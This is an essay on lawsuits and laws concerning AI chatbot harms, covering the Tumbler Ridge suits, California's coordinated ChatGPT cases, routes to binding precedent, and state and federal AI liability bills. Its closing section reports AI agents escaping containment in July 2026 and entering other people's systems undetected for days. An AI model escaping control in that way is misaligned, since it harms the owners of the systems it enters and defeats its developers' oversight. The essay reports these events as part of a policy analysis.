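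A better test may come from the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco (Michigan Public, 2026). According to the families' law firm, OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account eight months earlier (Edelson PC, 2026). A safety team allegedly found a credible threat and urged the company to tell the Canadian police, but company leaders allegedly overruled the team and closed the account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Sam Altman apologised publicly. If the other allegations are true, these families have much better evidence that OpenAI knew of a threat than the widow in the Florida State University case, where nobody had reported the gunman. It would therefore be in OpenAI's interest to settle with the Canadian families and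 seek its ruling on duty in Florida.

### Where the main cases stand

No other court has to follow any result in this table. The last column lists the appeal court that could still issue a ruling that others must follow.

| Case | Trial court | Claim | Stage in early December 2026 | Result so far | Appeal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal, Florida | Product liability, negligence | Settled | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss | None now |
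| *Walters v. OpenAI* | State, Georgia | Defamation | Summary judgment in May 2025 | OpenAI won | No appeal reported |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | State, Delaware | Defamation | Settled | No ruling | None now |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | State, Delaware | Defamation | Before trial | Claim survived a motion to dismiss | Delaware Supreme Court |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | State, San Francisco | Product liability, negligence | Before trial | No ruling on liability reported | California Court of Appeal |
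| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal, San Francisco | Product liability, negligence | Before trial | Judge refused to pause the case | Ninth Circuit |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Federal, San Francisco | Negligence, product liability, aiding and abetting | Filed in April 2026 | No ruling reported | Ninth Circuit |
| Florida State University suits | Federal, Florida | Negligence, product liability | OpenAI has moved to dismiss one suit | No ruling reported | Eleventh Circuit |
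| *Doe v. OpenAI* (stalking) | State, San Francisco | Negligent entrustment and others | Before trial | Temporary order kept the user's account blocked | California Court of Appeal |
| Nine states' suits | State, one in each | Mainly deceptive practices | Early | No ruling on liability reported | Each state's own |

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The California proceeding, officially Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, is the most likely to produce an appellate ruling on whether chatbots are products, because it has the most claimants and California's courts decide what California law means. Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge without merging them into a single lawsuit.

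Reports differ on how many cases the coordinated ChatGPT proceeding in California first covered. Judge Stephen Murphy's written order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists 12 from four counties. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), published the day before he signed it, counted 13. The extra case is probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Claimants' lawyers had listed it in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court, but Murphy saw no sign that they had given proper notice of it, so he left it for the next judge. In March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an initial batch of 10. The number had risen to 33 by 1 December.

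Edelson represents the Raines and Suzanne Adams's estate, the two sets of claimants that opposed coordination. Three months later, the firm filed the Tumbler Ridge suits in federal court, where a California coordination judge has no power over them.

According to MLex, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, warned the claimants' lead lawyers on appointing them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would reorganise the team if they could not cooperate. The claimants' lawyers had predicted in their petition that every case would face a demurrer on much the same grounds, probably including the First Amendment. No demurrer ruling or trial date appears to have been reported by early December.

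An individual claimant benefits mainly from shared work. The petition estimated that preparing just eight cases would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Each employee can now testify once for all the cases. A claimant also avoids the risk that a judge in one county will call ChatGPT a product while a judge in another dismisses an identical claim. Murphy also designated the First Appellate District of the Court of Appeal to review the rulings, so one appeal could settle a question for every case in the group.

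This delays the claimant's case, as it did for the Raines when Murphy paused theirs, and gives the claimant less control over it. The lead lawyers choose which arguments to put first, and if they make a weak argument on behalf of all the claimants, all of them can lose on it. Murphy's order still allows individual trials, but the court may try another claimant's case first.

The social media litigation suggests how long the ChatGPT cases could take. The Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled in October 2023 on a demurrer to a master complaint, a shared document to which each claimant adds a short form about their own injury. The first verdict came 29 months later. If Schulman rules on a demurrer in January 2027 and the ChatGPT cases move at the same speed, the first jury verdict would come in about June 2029, and an appeal court might rule in 2031.

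The cases may end without a verdict. In arguing for coordination, the claimants' lawyers told the court that settlement of mass injury claims is "almost always premised on" bringing the cases together. The prospect of settlement gives the families a good reason to want coordination, but it also makes a precedent less likely.

### Lyons and the parallel federal track

OpenAI tried to keep the dispute over Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother in one court. Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) describes the company's March 2026 motion against the federal suit. The motion relied on *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), which lets a federal court step aside for a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances.

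On 13 April, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit. According to Daily Journal, he found that none of the factors in the *Colorado River* test favoured OpenAI, said that duplicate proceedings are common, and wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that he had to defer. Two courts in the same city will therefore consider largely the same claims about the same model, and appeals from them would go to different courts.

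The state appeal would carry more weight on questions of state law. The Ninth Circuit would normally follow a published decision of California's Court of Appeal on such a question, but Schulman could disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

Having two tracks helps claimants slightly. OpenAI cannot end the question by settling one case, and if it loses one, the defeat may carry over to the other. Courts can stop a company from reopening an issue that it fully contested and lost, even against a new opponent. Soelberg's estate would not be bound if the bank lost, because it took no part in the bank's case. But OpenAI's lawyers can use what they learn in the faster case to prepare for the slower one.

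### Five routes to binding precedent

The times here are rough estimates and vary a good deal between courts.

| Route | Who controls it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Early appeal in federal court | The trial judge must certify the question, and the appeals court must then accept it | Weeks for permission, then a year or more |
| Writ in California | Either side can ask, and the Court of Appeal can refuse without giving reasons | Weeks for a refusal, several months to a year for an opinion |
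| Question certified to a state supreme court | Usually a federal appeals court asks, and the state court may decline | A year or more on top of the federal appeal |
| Appeal after judgment | The losing party | One to two years after the judgment |
| Publication of the opinion | The appeal judges, and in California also the state's supreme court | Weeks to a few months |

A writ is an order from a higher court telling a trial judge to change a ruling while the case continues. If Schulman rejects OpenAI's demurrer, the company could ask for a writ to get the ruling reviewed before trial. The Court of Appeal denies most such requests in a line or two, and those denials set no precedent.

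Certification offers the best ruling because a state supreme court's answer binds every court that applies that state's law, including federal courts. But California and Florida accept questions only from appellate courts, so Seeborg, a district judge, could not ask California's supreme court whether ChatGPT is a product. The Ninth Circuit would have to ask on appeal.

Claimants who lose early often reach an appeal court soonest, because they can appeal a dismissal without permission. *Herrick*, *Lemmon* and *Anderson* all reached the federal appeals courts this way. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Lemmon* 14 months after the dismissal. Garcia defeated the motion to dismiss, so she had nothing to appeal.

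A partial loss is the worst result for a test case because the lost question may never be appealed. While their negligence claims continued, the social media claimants could not appeal Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling that platforms are not products. After K.G.M. won on negligence, she had little reason to raise the point, and Meta and YouTube had no reason to challenge a ruling in their favour. A similar split decision from Schulman could keep the product question out of the appeal courts for years.

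A claimant can win on appeal without setting a precedent. Only about one in ten California Court of Appeal opinions is published as precedent. Anyone may write to ask the court to publish an opinion, or to ask the state's supreme court to withdraw one from publication. A company with many pending cases has a strong incentive to send such letters, but a family that has just won may not care whether its opinion is published. An advocacy group can help by sending its own letter, which takes a lawyer only a few hours.

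A settlement can block any of these routes, even after the judges have heard argument. California's appeal courts sometimes decide a settled case anyway if the question is important to the public, but neither side can count on it.

### Turning down an offer

A backer who wants a precedent needs a client who will refuse money, since the client decides whether to settle. Even when a firm's clients receive a joint offer, the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require each client to agree in writing after learning what the others will get. So 32 of 33 claimants cannot force the last one to settle, or stop that person from accepting a separate offer.

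California also penalizes plaintiffs who refuse a settlement offer and then win less at trial. Suppose OpenAI formally offers a family $3 million, the family declines, and a jury awards $2.5 million. Under section 998 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, the family cannot recover the costs it incurred after the offer and must pay OpenAI's costs from that period. The judge can add the company's expert fees. In a case with 15 experts, those fees could take a large part of the award. A family that wants to set a precedent should hear about this rule before the first offer arrives.

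Organisers have a few legitimate ways to reduce the risk. They can bring several cases that raise the same question, so that the others continue if one settles. They can look for claimants who want the product changed more than they want money. They can also bring similar cases after a settlement, because the model rules forbid deals in which a lawyer promises not to. For example, OpenAI could pay all of Edelson's current clients to settle, but it could not pay the firm to stay out of later cases.

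It would be wrong to press a grieving parent to hold out for a precedent that mostly benefits other people. If the public needs the ruling, a state attorney general is a better party to insist on it.

### How legislatures confirm or erase a ruling

Even a trial ruling that doesn't bind other courts can lead to legislation that does. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge treated an online service as the publisher of a user's post because the service moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to undo that decision.

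Legislatures can also end a line of cases before it produces a binding ruling. In 1987 California gave cigarette makers broad immunity from product liability claims. It repealed the immunity ten years later, but in *Myers v. Philip Morris* (2002) the state's supreme court held that the companies kept it for their conduct during those ten years. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, including suits already in progress. A legislature cannot reopen a final judgment, so a claimant's win is secure once all appeals are over.

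Legislatures can override some rulings in AI cases more easily than others. If California's supreme court held that a chatbot is a product, the state legislature could reverse that ruling the next year. But if the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars damages for a chatbot's output, neither Congress nor any state could reverse it by ordinary statute. An AI company therefore has more at stake in a constitutional ruling than in one on product law, whether it wins or loses.

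California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame other people. The law rules out the argument that Air Canada seemed to make about its chatbot, but OpenAI can still argue that Adam Raine's death had other causes.

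SB 243, which took effect on the same day, covers companion chatbots. Apart from the protocol on suicide, it requires operators to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, which could make a small claim worth a lawyer's time. The statute preserves claims under other laws, so a company cannot argue that following the statute satisfies the duty of care. Megan Garcia campaigned for the bill, so her case helped to change the law of a state where she had not sued.

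US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, the same month that Adam Raine's father and Garcia testified at a Senate hearing. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products, the question claimants have put the most effort into, but it would not resolve the First Amendment defence. Neither house appears to have passed it by early December 2026.

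### Proposals to override state law

The opposite proposals would limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order does not free companies from liability in court, as a lawyer's commentary in Bloomberg Government pointed out. A president cannot repeal state tort law by order. But the department has joined xAI's test case against Colorado's AI statute, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

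In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override many state AI laws and stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If "penalising" included awarding damages, such a statute could end the claims over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University while leaving suicide cases mostly unaffected. Congress does not appear to have passed one.

Small differences in wording could decide whether a federal AI law bars tort claims. In *Cipollone*, the Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" about smoking and health barred some claims for damages, because a duty enforced by damages is also a requirement. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about an unguarded boat propeller, it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" did not bar such claims, partly because the statute expressly preserved them. Claimants' groups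 should therefore pay at least as much attention to a federal bill's definitions as to its headline provisions.

States can shield developers as well. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for the gravest harms, such as 100 deaths, if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Proving negligence would not be enough to hold such a developer liable for those harms. OpenAI supported the bill, but it does not appear to have become law. Texas has a much narrower shield. Its 2025 AI statute gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised federal framework for managing AI risks, but the defence applies only when the state enforces that statute, so an injured Texan can still sue for negligence.

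### Are courts the right place to make these rules?

The complaint that courts are slow is justified here. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT before any court had ruled on whether its design was defective. A precedent set in 2031 may concern a product nobody has used for five years. It would still be useful if it dealt with duties that apply to later models, but less useful if it depended on how one version handled long conversations.

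Inconsistency is a fair objection too. As Bernard and Hendrix point out, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. A company could face nine different answers about one set of advertisements. But legislatures might not do better, since fifty of them can also disagree. Disagreement between courts has some value while the facts are new, because an appeal court can compare the results before it chooses a rule. Section 230 shows the danger of fixing a rule early. Congress wrote it in 1996 for message boards, and judges were still working out in 2026 how it applies to recommendation software and generated text.

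The objection that courts act only after the harm is stronger for some harms than others. In a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of a lawsuit controls risk better than rules made in advance. The threat works well if the company knows more about the danger than a regulator does, but badly if the company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued.

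The first condition favours courts in AI cases because developers hold the test results and chat logs, and discovery can bring out evidence that a regulator did not know to ask for. A family that sues over a chatbot's replies knows which company made the chatbot, and a company with billions in revenue can pay damages. The prospect of damages should influence the company's next design even if the case takes years.

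For escaped agents, the other two conditions favour regulation. According to the campaign groups' complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), OpenAI did not discover the July 2026 escape until days later, and AI companies were soon investigating thousands of similar events. Some victims may never learn whose software entered their systems. A catastrophe could also cost more than any developer owns, and potential losses beyond that amount give the developer no further incentive to be careful. Rules that require containment, testing and insurance before release would address both problems, but courts cannot easily write them in a dispute between two parties.
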